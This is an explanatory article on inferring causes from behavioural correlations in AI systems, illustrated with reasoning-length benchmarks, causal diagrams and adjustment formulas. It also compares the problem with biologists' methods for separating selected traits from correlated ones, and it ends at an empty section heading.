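# Inferring causes from behavioural correlations in AI systems when the mechanism is unknown

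## What does it mean to infer a cause from behaviour alone?

People judge an AI system mostly by its behaviour, such as its test scores, choices, failure rate and user ratings. Many of the patterns evaluators find in these records are correlations between a measurable feature of the systems and a result. Inferring a cause from behaviour alone means deciding whether the feature produces the result when nobody can trace the process inside the system that would connect them. Biologists studying natural selection and epidemiologists studying smoking worked on the same problem long before it arose for AI.

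A typical claim is that models that write longer reasoning succeed more often at office tasks, and that longer reasoning therefore helps. (Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.) Data support the first half of this claim. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim, and the median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Six models worked through the jobs one action at a time. Qwen 3.7-Plus generated about 29,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per job and finished 2.8% of the jobs, while Claude Opus 4.8 generated about 260,000 per job and finished 18.5%. Across the six models, the correlation between tokens and completion rate is about 0.91.

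The same results give some reason to hesitate before taking the further step of concluding that longer reasoning helps. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the jobs using about 37,000 tokens on each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 186,000 and finished 8.3%. That comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 could bundle several actions into one step, but so is the comparison behind the 0.91. Opus ran at its maximum thinking level and Qwen with thinking switched off, and the two come from different companies with different training. Token counts also include the text of actions, not just reasoning.

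### Prediction, intervention and mechanism

The claim combines three questions. The prediction question is whether knowing the length of a model's reasoning helps an evaluator guess how often the model succeeds. The intervention question is whether making the same model reason longer would make it succeed more often. The mechanism question is what happens between the longer text and the better answer.

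A stable correlation is enough for prediction, and some people only need to predict. *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* (Barrowman, 2014) gives the example of an insurer that charges more for a car model with many accidents. The car may be dangerous or it may attract reckless drivers, but the insurer's costs are the same either way. A firm choosing between finished AI models is in a similar position. A developer deciding whether to train a model to reason for longer needs to know the cause, because changing something that correlates with an outcome may not change the outcome. Barrowman notes, for example, that fever often precedes full-blown chickenpox, but lowering the fever with medicine does nothing to the infection.

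Researchers can mistake evidence that a behaviour predicts an outcome for evidence that it causes the outcome. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured the share of steps in a chain of thought that belong to abandoned approaches. They had models answer each problem 64 times and then picked the answer with the smallest share of abandoned steps. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this beat a random pick by roughly 5 to 13%, which they count as causal evidence. But the result is only evidence of prediction, because picking an answer doesn't change it, and any good marker of correctness would improve the pick, whether or not it caused the answer to be correct.

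In their other experiment, Feng and colleagues did intervene. They took wrong solutions by two models, deleted an abandoned branch from each, and let the model continue from there. DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time with the last such branch left in place and 23.8% of the time with it deleted. Across both models, the gains ranged from about 8 to 14 percentage points. Deleting abandoned branches therefore improved accuracy, at least for attempts that had originally gone wrong.

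Such a result still doesn't identify the mechanism. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) describe two accounts of why written reasoning improves answers. The steps may carry useful content, such as intermediate values, or the extra tokens may simply give the model more computation before it answers. Longer reasoning could help under either account, but meaningless padding should help only under the second. When Wang and Reid masked every number in the reasoning, wordier versions still improved accuracy, while filler of the same length recovered none of the benefit. They conclude that neither account fully explains their results on its own.

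Evaluators of AI systems rarely know the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs improve. No engineer writes the resulting rules, and the weights do not read as an explanation even to people who have them. The training data would at least show what a model had practised on, but developers disclose little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and found them most opaque about training data and training compute. Some of the fall may come from the indicators and companies added in 2025. Outsiders can also reach many of the strongest models only through a chat window or a programming interface, so they cannot inspect or alter the weights. They can still observe behaviour. Anyone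 with access can give two systems the same tasks and count the successes, however differently the systems work inside.

### Six terms and their diagrams

A trait, T, is a measurable feature of a system, such as the length of its answers or its score on a benchmark. An outcome, Y, is the result the trait supposedly affects, such as task success or harm in use. A causal diagram draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly cause the second, so the claim about reasoning length is written T → Y.

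An intervention sets the trait from outside, whereas observation records whatever value the trait already has. In the diagram, an intervention on T removes every arrow that points into T and leaves the others in place. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an extreme case, in which the researchers ran 14 models on 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. The factors that normally make one model wordier than another therefore could not affect how much reasoning the models wrote.

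A confounder (C) is a common cause of a trait (T) and an outcome (Y), written T ← C → Y. It makes the two correlate even if neither affects the other, as hot weather does with ice cream sales and violent crime. A model's training is a likely confounder of reasoning length and success. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the better performance of reasoning models partly to their longer thinking and partly to the training itself. Training therefore affects length and also affects success directly.

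Confounders can greatly affect the correlation between reasoning length and accuracy, which changes as the comparison narrows. Across the six models in *OSWorld 2.0*, it is strongly positive. Within a single model, hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so difficulty alone can make long reasoning look harmful. Feng and colleagues controlled for difficulty by collecting 16 attempts at each question and comparing each attempt with the average for its question. For most models, the shorter attempts were still more accurate. *Re²* (2026) found the same with 128 attempts per problem, and suggests that a critical early mistake, such as a wrong solution path, typically makes an attempt both long and unsuccessful. Wang and Reid narrowed the comparison further, to attempts that followed the same plan. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, the correlation then shrank from −0.252 to about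 zero. A few models did benefit from longer reasoning, notably the released versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which gained about 2 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark.

A mediator lies on the causal path from trait to outcome (T → M → Y). In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on professional work from 44 occupations. When they gave GPT-5 a prompt that urged it to check its work thoroughly, the share of agents that inspected their own files as images rose from 15% to 97%, and the model's win rate in human comparisons rose by 5 percentage points. If the prompt raised the win rate only by increasing inspection, then the prompt is the trait and inspection is the mediator. An analyst who compared only runs with equal amounts of inspection would find that the prompt made no difference, because holding inspection constant removes the prompt's effect.

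A mediator and a confounder can produce the same pattern of correlations. In both T → M → Y and T ← C → Y, the trait (T) correlates with the outcome (Y), and the correlation vanishes once the analyst holds the middle variable fixed. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, call such diagrams equivalent, meaning that no amount of observational data on the three variables can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the knowledge that a developer finished training the model before anyone wrote the prompt.

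A collider is a common effect of two variables (T → S ← Y). It does not make those variables correlated, but selecting cases by it can. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are fast, half are accurate, and the two traits are independent. The developer releases every candidate that is fast or accurate and scraps the rest. Among the released models, half of the fast ones are accurate, but all of the slow ones are. An outsider who studies only released models will wrongly conclude that speed reduces accuracy. Pearl and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two coins and a bell that rings when at least one coin lands heads.

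### What counts as an effect

Statisticians define an effect by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Let i stand for one model attempting one task, and let the trait take two values, 1 for long reasoning and 0 for short. Then Y_i(1) is the outcome that would follow if the reasoning were long, Y_i(0) the outcome that would follow if it were short, and the effect is the difference:

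Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Each attempt has only one length, so at most one of the two outcomes can be observed. Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" (quoted in Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges in Statistics*). Researchers therefore usually try to estimate the average difference over many cases, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E denotes the expected value, or average. The problem is milder for AI systems than for patients, because an evaluator can run the same model on the same task again with a different setting.

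The distinction between observing and intervening has its own notation. E[Y | T=t] is the average outcome among systems that happen to have the trait at level t. E[Y | do(T=t)] is the average outcome if somebody set the trait to t in every system. Comparing systems as they come yields differences of the observational kind, and these split into two parts:

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0])

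The first term on the right is the effect of long reasoning on the models that use it, and the bracket is the advantage those models would have had anyway. Suppose long reasoners finish 60% of their tasks and short reasoners finish 30%, but the long reasoners would have finished 55% with short reasoning. Then 5 points of the 30-point gap are the effect of long reasoning, and the other 25 are the existing advantage. The evaluator can observe the 60% and the 30% but not the 55%, which is needed to divide the gap this way.

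The notation also obscures the requirement that do(T=t) stand for something a person could actually do. Patwardhan and colleagues ran the models o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and performance rose with effort. They intervened on the effort setting rather than directly on length. Higher effort may both lengthen the reasoning and change its content, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Wang and Reid instead rewrote the reasoning in wordier form while holding its content constant, and the typical gain was 1 to 4 percentage points. Padding is a third way to lengthen reasoning, and the question "Does longer reasoning help?" has no single answer until someone specifies which way is meant.

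### A worked example

Let C be a model's general capability, roughly the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores across models. Let T be the length of its reasoning and Y its success at office tasks, with all three on a scale where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation 1. Suppose that C correlates 0.8 with T and 0.7 with Y, and that T has no effect on Y whatever. The diagram is T ← C → Y, and as equations:

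T = 0.8C + U_T

Y = 0.7C + U_Y

The U terms represent all other influences and are independent of C and of each other. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, describes a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright devised in 1921. Each path between two variables that doesn't run through a collider contributes the product of its coefficients, and the correlation between the variables is the sum of these products. Only one path joins T and Y here, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

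An evaluator who had never heard of C would find that reasoning length accounts for 31% of the variance in success (0.56 squared), and might well recommend longer reasoning. The partial correlation, which is the correlation left between T and Y after adjustment for C, exposes the mistake:

(0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0 / 0.43 = 0

Among models of equal capability, reasoning length is unrelated to success. A model whose reasoning is one standard deviation longer than average will, on average, score 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, but lengthening a model's reasoning by the same amount will not improve its score. In the notation for observing and intervening, E[Y | T=t] is 0.56t, while E[Y | do(T=t)] is 0 for every t.

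Other explanations fit the figure of 0.56 equally well. If we add an arrow from T to Y with strength a, and call the strength of the arrow from C to Y b, Wright's rule gives a correlation of a + 0.8b. This is 0.56 if longer reasoning helps, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.325, and also if it does harm, with a = −0.2 and b = 0.95. Someone who has measured only T and Y therefore can't tell whether the trait is useless, helpful or harmful. Measuring C would distinguish these cases, because its correlation with Y would be 0.70 if the trait is useless, 0.565 if it is helpful and 0.79 if it is harmful, provided that the measurement is accurate and C is the only common cause.

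## When does a correlation license a causal claim?

Measuring capability was enough in the worked example because capability was the only common cause of reasoning length and success. In real comparisons, analysts can rarely be sure that the variables they measured are the only common causes. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives three conditions under which an observational comparison can stand in for an experiment. Cases with the same confounder values must be interchangeable apart from the trait (exchangeability), every value of the trait must occur at every level of the confounders (positivity), and the trait must correspond to a definite intervention (consistency). If all three hold, the effect is identified, meaning that an analyst can compute it from the data.

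Their running example is an invented study of 20 heart patients in which transplants have no effect and look harmful only because doctors operate more often on sicker people. Seven of the 13 patients who receive a transplant die (54%), compared with three of the seven who don't (43%). Twelve of the 20 patients were in critical condition at the start, and nine of those 12 received a transplant, compared with four of the other eight. The death rate is two thirds among critical patients and a quarter among the rest, with or without a transplant.

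### The back-door formula

The calculation that removes such a gap is the back-door adjustment formula, which Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, derives from causal diagrams. For averages, it reads:

E[Y | do(T=t)] = Σ_c E[Y | T=t, C=c] × Pr(C=c)

The left side is the average outcome under intervention. On the right, E[Y | T=t, C=c] is the average outcome observed among cases with the trait at t and the confounder at c. Pr(C=c) is the share of all cases with the confounder at c, and Σ_c sums the products over every level of the confounder. Of the heart patients, 40% were not critical and 60% were, so the death rate if everyone had a transplant would be ¼ × 0.4 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.5. The rate if nobody had one would also be 0.5.

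The raw death rates combine the same group averages, but weight them by Pr(C=c | T=t), the share of critical patients among those who had that treatment. That share is 9 in 13 for transplant patients and 3 in 7 for the others, whereas the formula gives both treatments the same mix of patients.

A back-door path is any path from T to Y that starts with an arrow pointing into T. Pearl's criterion for choosing C requires that nothing in C be an effect of T and that C block every back-door path. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path unless we hold it or one of its effects fixed.

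Analysts don't always have to measure a common cause to remove the confounding it creates. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that they can instead adjust for any variable further along the confounding path. Suppose a developer's budget improves a model's success (Y) directly, but affects the length of its reasoning (T) only through the choice of training recipe. The confounding path is T ← recipe ← budget → Y, and adjusting for the recipe is enough to block it, even if the budget stays secret.

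### Exchangeability

Exchangeability means that, among cases with the same C, the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are independent of T. For example, if two groups of models are equally capable and only one reasons at length, exchangeability implies that this group would have done as well as the other, on average, if it had kept its reasoning short.

One unmeasured variable can break this condition. Hernán and Robins imagine doctors who prefer to give heart transplants to nonsmokers. Transplant patients would then live longer than equally critical patients without a transplant, even if the operation did nothing. An AI developer could cause the same problem by training a model heavily on office work, if that training both lengthens the model's reasoning and teaches it how expense claims work. Adjusting for general capability would not remove this problem, because the extra training might barely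 change a general score.

Some differences between the groups need no adjustment. Transplant patients also differ from the others in tissue type, because surgeons match hearts to recipients, but tissue type doesn't predict death in this example. It is hard to know which differences are harmless in this way, because nobody observes how the long reasoners would have done with short reasoning. Measuring more variables makes the condition more plausible but can't confirm it, though a sensitivity analysis can be used to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result.

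### Positivity

Positivity requires Pr(T=t | C=c) > 0 for every value t of the trait under comparison and every level c of the confounders that occurs in the population. If doctors gave a transplant to every critical patient, the data would hold no information about how critical patients fare without one.

AI traits are prone to this failure because strong traits seldom occur in weak models. A model that becomes incoherent after a page will not produce a coherent plan of 500 steps, so there may be no weak models that write long plans. Suppose half of all models are weak and none of those writes long plans. Weak models finish 30% of their tasks. Strong models finish 70% with short plans and 80% with long ones. If every model wrote short plans, the average completion rate would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50%. If every model wrote long plans, the average would be 40% plus half of the weak models'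 unknown completion rate with long plans, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The effect of long plans on the average therefore lies between −10 and +40 percentage points.

A regression would still produce a single estimate. If it assumes that long plans add the same amount at every level of capability, its estimate for weak models will be the 10 points observed in strong ones, even though the data on weak models provide no evidence for that number. It is safer to limit the claim to strong models, where both kinds of plan occur, since positivity matters only for the population the claim is about.

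Unlike exchangeability, positivity can be checked by counting models, and there are often too few. For example, sorting 20 models by four capability bands and five developers gives 20 groups. Each group needs at least one model with the trait and one without, which requires at least 40 models, twice as many as there are. Each confounder the analyst adjusts for to achieve exchangeability makes positivity harder to satisfy.

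### Consistency

Consistency means that a case observed with the trait at t has the outcome it would have had if somebody had set the trait to t, or Y = Y(t) whenever T = t. It fails if different ways of setting the trait to t lead to different outcomes. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. So "the outcome if he gained 20 kilograms" has no single value.

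"More aligned" is at least as vague as "heavier". A developer could raise a model's score on an alignment test by training it to refuse more requests, by removing dangerous material from its training data, or by adding instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The score might rise by the same amount in all three cases, but the effects on harm could differ. A model that refuses too often may drive people to a less careful competitor, a model without dangerous knowledge cannot leak it, and anyone who controls the instructions can delete them. A correlation between alignment scores and harm across finished models averages over whatever mix of methods their developers used.

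A study can leave some details of the cause unspecified. For example, a study of exercise need not say whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park. Experts decide which details matter, and they can be wrong. The data must also include the version of the cause being studied. If a hospital wants to know how patients would fare with surgeons who have done at least ten transplants, records from surgeons who have done five to nine may not be enough to tell.

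### Can a trait be a cause?

Some statisticians go further and deny that traits can be causes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, restricts causes to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment, even if the experiment would be unethical or too expensive. According to Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, Holland and Donald Rubin had summed up this position as "no causation without manipulation".

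Holland counts something as a cause only if it could have been different for the same unit, and illustrates this with three explanations of a student's good exam result. "Her teacher coached her" names a cause, because the teacher could have chosen not to. "She is a woman" names an attribute. Changing it would make her a different unit, so the statement can only mean that women did better than men. "She studied" is a hard case because an experimenter can't assign voluntary effort. By this standard, a reasoning setting can be a cause of an AI model's success, since a user can change it and keep the same model. General capability looks more like an attribute, because retraining to change it would also produce a model with different weights.

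Obesity became the main test case. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that studies linking obesity to mortality violate consistency, because they don't specify how body mass index would change, and different methods may lead to different death rates at the same index. Pearl rejects this argument in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He uses do(obesity=x) to mean an imaginary minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, including diet and exercise. He attributes the side effects of real methods to the methods rather than to obesity.

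Pearl points out that nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet tyre pressure plainly affects how bumpy a ride feels. Knowing the effect of a variable is also useful when that variable is hard to change directly. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but if they learned that smoking had no effect on cancer, they would know that no anti-smoking policy could reduce cancer by reducing smoking. An experiment that tested only advertising would have to be repeated wherever people respond to advertising differently.

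The philosopher James Woodward also defines causes through interventions, but he doesn't require that humans be able to carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives his conditions for an intervention on T with respect to Y. The intervention must take complete control of T, affect Y only through T, share no cause with Y that affects Y other than through T, and leave the other causes of Y unchanged. Giving patients an inert pill doesn't meet these conditions if the act of treatment makes them feel better. Training a model on long worked solutions doesn't meet them either if the solutions also teach the model mathematics, because the training then improves success other than through length.

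Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object to limiting causes to what people can currently change. Doctors considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins could treat it effectively. Hernán and Robins now accept much of this point, writing that a well-defined intervention need not be feasible and that the effects of genetic variants were well defined before anyone could edit genes. They still object to vagueness, which is a serious problem for causal claims about AI. Pearl's defence of treating obesity as a cause assumes that a fuller list of bodily factors could replace body mass index, which he concedes is a coarse proxy. Nobody has a comparable list for alignment, so "more aligned models do less harm" doesn't describe an effect of a definite size, though "this training method reduces harm" can.

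Whether an effect is well defined also depends on the outcome. Hernán and Robins note that obesity has a well-defined effect on job interviews when employers see only a résumé and a photograph, because employers respond to how the applicant looks, regardless of how the applicant came to look that way. The length of an AI system's answer is similar if the outcome is a rating from someone who sees only the text. But if the outcome is whether the answer is correct, how the model came to write more matters a great deal.

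### Designs that work without the mechanism

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that many central decisions in developing language models are causal tasks. Three designs can answer causal questions even when no one knows how the model works, but each requires knowing something about how the trait got its value.

Randomization sets the trait by chance. An evaluator could toss a coin before each task to decide whether a model runs at low or high reasoning effort, then compare the success rates. Task difficulty cannot influence the coin, so the two groups of tasks differ only by chance, and those differences matter less as the number of tasks grows. The design assumes that the assignment was random and that the model ran at the assigned effort.

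An evaluator can also run each task under both settings. According to Hernán and Robins, if the order isn't randomized, this comparison is valid only if the first treatment doesn't affect the second period and neither the treatment's effect nor the untreated outcome changes over time. They consider the first condition implausible for the medical treatments they study, but it is much easier to meet with an AI model, which an evaluator can restart from the same weights with an empty memory. A provider can still bias the comparison by updating the model between runs without notice, and randomizing the order protects the estimated average effect against such drift.

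An instrumental variable (Z) is useful when a researcher can influence the trait but not control it. The instrument must change the trait, must share no unmeasured cause with the outcome, and must affect the outcome only through the trait. If the trait's effect is the same in every case, that effect is:

(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[T | Z=1] − E[T | Z=0])

Dividing an instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the trait estimates the trait's effect on the outcome. The *GDPval* prompt to check work thoroughly can serve as an instrument, with visual inspection of files as the trait. The prompt raised the win rate by 5 points and the rate of inspection by 82 points, so inspecting files would raise the chance of winning by about 6 points (5/0.82). This assumes that the prompt helped only through inspection. It probably improved other habits too, in which case 6 points is too high.

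Pearl warns that the formula also assumes inspection has the same effect on every run. If inspection helps some runs more than others, an instrument generally gives only upper and lower bounds on the average effect, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. The same problem arises in drug trials when patients don't take the pills assigned to them.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control sets the trait. Suppose a fault at an AI provider cuts off long reasoning for one afternoon in half of its data centres. If requests reach data centres regardless of their content, researchers can compare success in the two halves almost as if the provider had chosen the affected half at random. The comparison assumes that the halves have no other systematic difference that affects success. That assumption would fail if the affected data centres served a region where people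 were at work and asking harder questions, or if the fault also disabled web search.

### The front-door method

The front-door method allows a hidden confounder to remain, but it needs a measured mediator. Pearl illustrates it with smoking (T), tar in the lungs (M), lung cancer (Y) and an unmeasured gene that might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. The mediator must carry the whole effect of T on Y. No back-door path may connect T and M, and T must block every back-door path between M and Y. The formula is then:

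E[Y | do(T=t)] = Σ_m Pr(M=m | T=t) × Σ_t′ E[Y | T=t′, M=m] × Pr(T=t′)

The first factor gives the amount of tar that follows from smoking at level t. It can be estimated directly from the data, because nothing else connects smoking and tar. The inner sum gives the effect of tar on cancer, using an ordinary back-door adjustment for smoking in which t′ runs over all levels of smoking. If all the relationships are linear, the total effect is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose an extra standard deviation of reasoning length leads a model to check its work 0.5 standard deviations more, and an extra standard deviation of checking raises success by 0.4 when reasoning length is held fixed. An extra standard deviation of reasoning length then raises success by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

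The front-door method is hardest to use when the mechanism is unknown, because it requires knowing how the trait works, whereas the other designs require knowing how it got its value. An evaluator would have to know that longer reasoning helps only by increasing checking, and that more capable models don't check more at a given reasoning length. Both are doubtful, since longer reasoning can also help by storing intermediate results, and more capable models may check more at any length.

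### When adjustment creates the error

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Holding a mediator fixed removes the effect that passes through it, as with file inspection in *GDPval*. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable the mediator affects can also remove part of that effect. If longer reasoning helps a coding model by making it run more tests, then adjusting for the size of its test logs will remove some of the benefit from the estimate, even though the logs don't affect the model's performance.

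Adjusting for an instrument can also increase the bias from confounding. Suppose reasoning length has no effect on success, a default setting correlates 0.8 with length, and an unmeasured confounder affects length with strength 0.4 and success with strength 0.5. Regressing success on length alone gives a false effect of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Adding the setting to the regression raises it to 0.20/(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.56. This happens because the setting accounts for 64% of the variation in length, all of it free of confounding. Adjusting for the setting removes that variation, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains.

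Adjusting for a collider can mislead even when the collider precedes the trait. Suppose that consumer-focused companies train their models to give long answers, that companies with strong research teams build more successful models, and that consumer focus and research strength are independent. Both attract press attention before a release, in equal measure, and nothing else affects it. If consumer focus correlates 0.7 with answer length and research strength correlates 0.7 with success, then length and success are uncorrelated. Among models with equal press attention, however, their partial correlation is −0.32, because a company that gets the same attention with less consumer focus must have a stronger research team. An analyst who adjusted for every measurable difference between the companies would wrongly conclude that long answers make models less successful.

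A capability score can be a collider too. If an evaluator runs the benchmarks with long reasoning switched on, the score (S) depends on both reasoning length (T) and underlying capability (C), which also affects task performance (Y). The diagram then contains T → S ← C → Y. Of two models with the same score, the one that reasoned longer is probably less capable, so it will tend to do worse on tasks where long reasoning makes no difference. Adjusting for the score can therefore make long reasoning look harmful when it has no effect.

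## How did biologists separate selected traits from correlated ones?

Biologists studying natural selection have long had to decide which of several correlated traits affects survival or reproduction. Charles Darwin raised the problem in *Laws of Variation*, the fifth chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859). By "correlation of growth" he meant that the parts of a body are so connected during development that when selection changes one, others change too. The reason for the connection was often obscure. Blue-eyed cats tended to be deaf, for example, and pigeons with feathered feet had skin between their outer toes. Darwin concluded that structures naturalists considered important might result entirely from such correlations and be of no use to the species.

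Darwin also saw that traits can occur together even when their growth is not linked. A whole group of species may share two unrelated traits because a common ancestor acquired first one and then the other. Selection can also cause traits to occur together. For example, winged seeds never occur in fruits that stay closed. Darwin's explanation was that wings give a plant an advantage only if the wind can reach its seeds.

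The statistician Karl Pearson gave this last idea a mathematical form in "On the Influence of Natural Selection on the Variability and Correlation of Organs". The Royal Society lists the paper among *Papers read to the Society, January 23, 1902* (1902) and published it on 1 January 1903. Blanford (1902), one of its referees, wrote in *Referee's report by William Thomas Blanford* that the paper had puzzled him more than it enlightened him.

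Pearson found that the correlation between two organs varied from one local race of a species to another. Some researchers had hoped it would be the same in every race, so that it could be used to identify the species. Pearson reasoned that if selection had made the races different, it must also have changed their correlations. He concluded that it was "impossible to regard all correlation as evidence of a causal nexus".

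Pearson assumed that traits and the chance of survival both follow bell curves. Suppose, for example, that the lengths of a crab's left and right claws vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the chance of survival falls along a bell curve of standard deviation 1 as the difference between them grows. Among the survivors, the two lengths will have a correlation of 0.5, although neither affects the other. Survival is a collider because both lengths affect it, and measuring only living crabs selects cases by survival.

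### Adaptive stories

Biologists kept explaining traits one at a time despite Pearson's warning. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked this practice, which they called the adaptationist programme. Biologists divided an organism into traits and told a story about how selection had shaped each one for its function. If a trait seemed poorly suited to its function, they called it a compromise between competing demands, and so still attributed it to selection.

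Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The arches make these spaces unavoidable, although the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the spaces might seem to have been made for them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biological traits were by-products in the same way. One of their alternatives to adaptation is that a trait's form may be a "correlated consequence of selection directed elsewhere", an idea they trace to Darwin's correlation of growth. For example, the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk as a by-product of growth patterns that enlarged the head and hind limbs, even if the animal used them to help itself up from the ground, as a museum label suggested.

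Gould and Lewontin also objected to how little evidence adaptive stories required. David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs appeared and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model less each time and almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash took this as evidence that males guard against rivals most fiercely while paternity is still at stake. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males may have recognised the model, since they had seen it more often by the later nesting stages. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs appeared. When another team found no such behaviour in eastern bluebirds, it kept the story and added that replacement females might be scarcer in that species.

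### Lande and Arnold's method

Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed measuring selection instead of relying on such stories. In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), they showed how to estimate selection on several traits at once. Until then, field biologists had usually studied one trait at a time, according to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023), a review of the method's first 40 years.

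The method starts from relative fitness, w, which is an individual's survival or number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection differential, s, is the mean of a trait after selection (z̄*) minus its mean before (z̄). Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives the identity that connects the two:

s = z̄* − z̄ = Cov(w, z)

This holds because the mean after selection is the average of the trait weighted by relative fitness, and relative fitness averages 1. If four birds have beaks 8, 9, 10 and 11 millimetres deep, and only the two with the deepest beaks survive, the birds' relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The mean depth rises from 9.5 to 10.5 millimetres, so s is 1 millimetre, and the covariance of depth with relative fitness is also 1 millimetre.

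The differential measures how much a trait changed, whatever the reason. To find the reason, Lande and Arnold used the covariances among the traits. Let P_ij be the covariance of traits i and j, or the variance of trait i if i and j are the same. Let β_j be the selection gradient of trait j, which is the change in relative fitness for each unit of that trait when the other measured traits stay constant. The differential of trait i is then a sum over all n traits:

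s_i = β_1P_i1 + β_2P_i2 + … + β_nP_in

One term in the sum is the trait's own gradient multiplied by its own variance, and the rest come from selection on the traits that correlate with it. If s and β stand for the full lists of differentials and gradients, and P for the table of variances and covariances, the equations together read s = Pβ. A biologist can measure s and P, and solving for the gradients gives:

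β = P⁻¹s

These are the same numbers that a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the traits would produce.

Suppose a drought kills many of the lizards on an island. Body size and leg length, both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, correlate 0.8. The survivors are on average 0.5 standard deviations larger than the original population, and their legs are 0.4 standard deviations longer, so s = (0.5, 0.4). The gradients are:

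β for body size = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5

β for leg length = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

Leg length is associated with survival but has no direct effect on it. The survivors have longer legs only because they are larger.

Now suppose the biologist never measured body size. With one standardized trait, P is 1, so the gradient equals the differential. Leg length gets a gradient of 0.4, although the lizards and the drought are the same. An evaluator who records the length of an AI system's reasoning but not its capability can make the same mistake.

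### From one generation to the next

Everything so far happens within a single generation, and none of it requires knowledge of genes. Lande and Arnold treated selection and inheritance as separate processes, since a drought can favour large lizards even if size isn't heritable at all. To predict the next generation, a biologist also needs G, the table of genetic variances and covariances:

Δz̄ = Gβ

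Here Δz̄ is the change in trait means from one generation to the next. Holsinger's derivation assumes that the effects of genes simply add up, that they relate linearly to the measured traits, and that the environment causes the same amount of variation in every genotype.

If half of the variation and covariation in the lizards' traits is genetic, then the variances in G are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.4. Mean body size will rise by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 standard deviations, and mean leg length will rise by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though longer legs don't improve survival.

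A biologist who measured only legs would make the same forecast. For a single trait, the predicted change is heritability multiplied by the selection differential, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The forecast is correct even though the causal conclusion is wrong, but its accuracy depends on the genetic link between the traits. Suppose instead that both traits are 10% heritable and correlate only because of the conditions in which the lizards grew up. The single-trait forecast for legs would then be 0.04, but the true change would be 0.

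Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a related trade-off. A biologist can estimate the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness in a single analysis, without first listing every other trait that matters. But this estimate can't separate direct selection on the trait from selection on traits correlated with it. Selection gradients can, but only for the traits included in the regression.

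Arnold also used the equation in reverse, to estimate the selection that could have produced an existing difference. Garter snakes in inland California have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than those on the coast. With G estimated from mothers and their offspring, the required selection gradients total 0.414 for the body and 0.134 for the tail. Direct selection then accounts for 91% of the difference in body vertebrae but only 51% of the difference in tail vertebrae, with the rest of the tail difference resulting from selection on body vertebrae. As Holsinger notes, the calculation assumes that G stayed constant and that selection, rather than random drift, made the populations differ.

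### Sparrows and stink bugs

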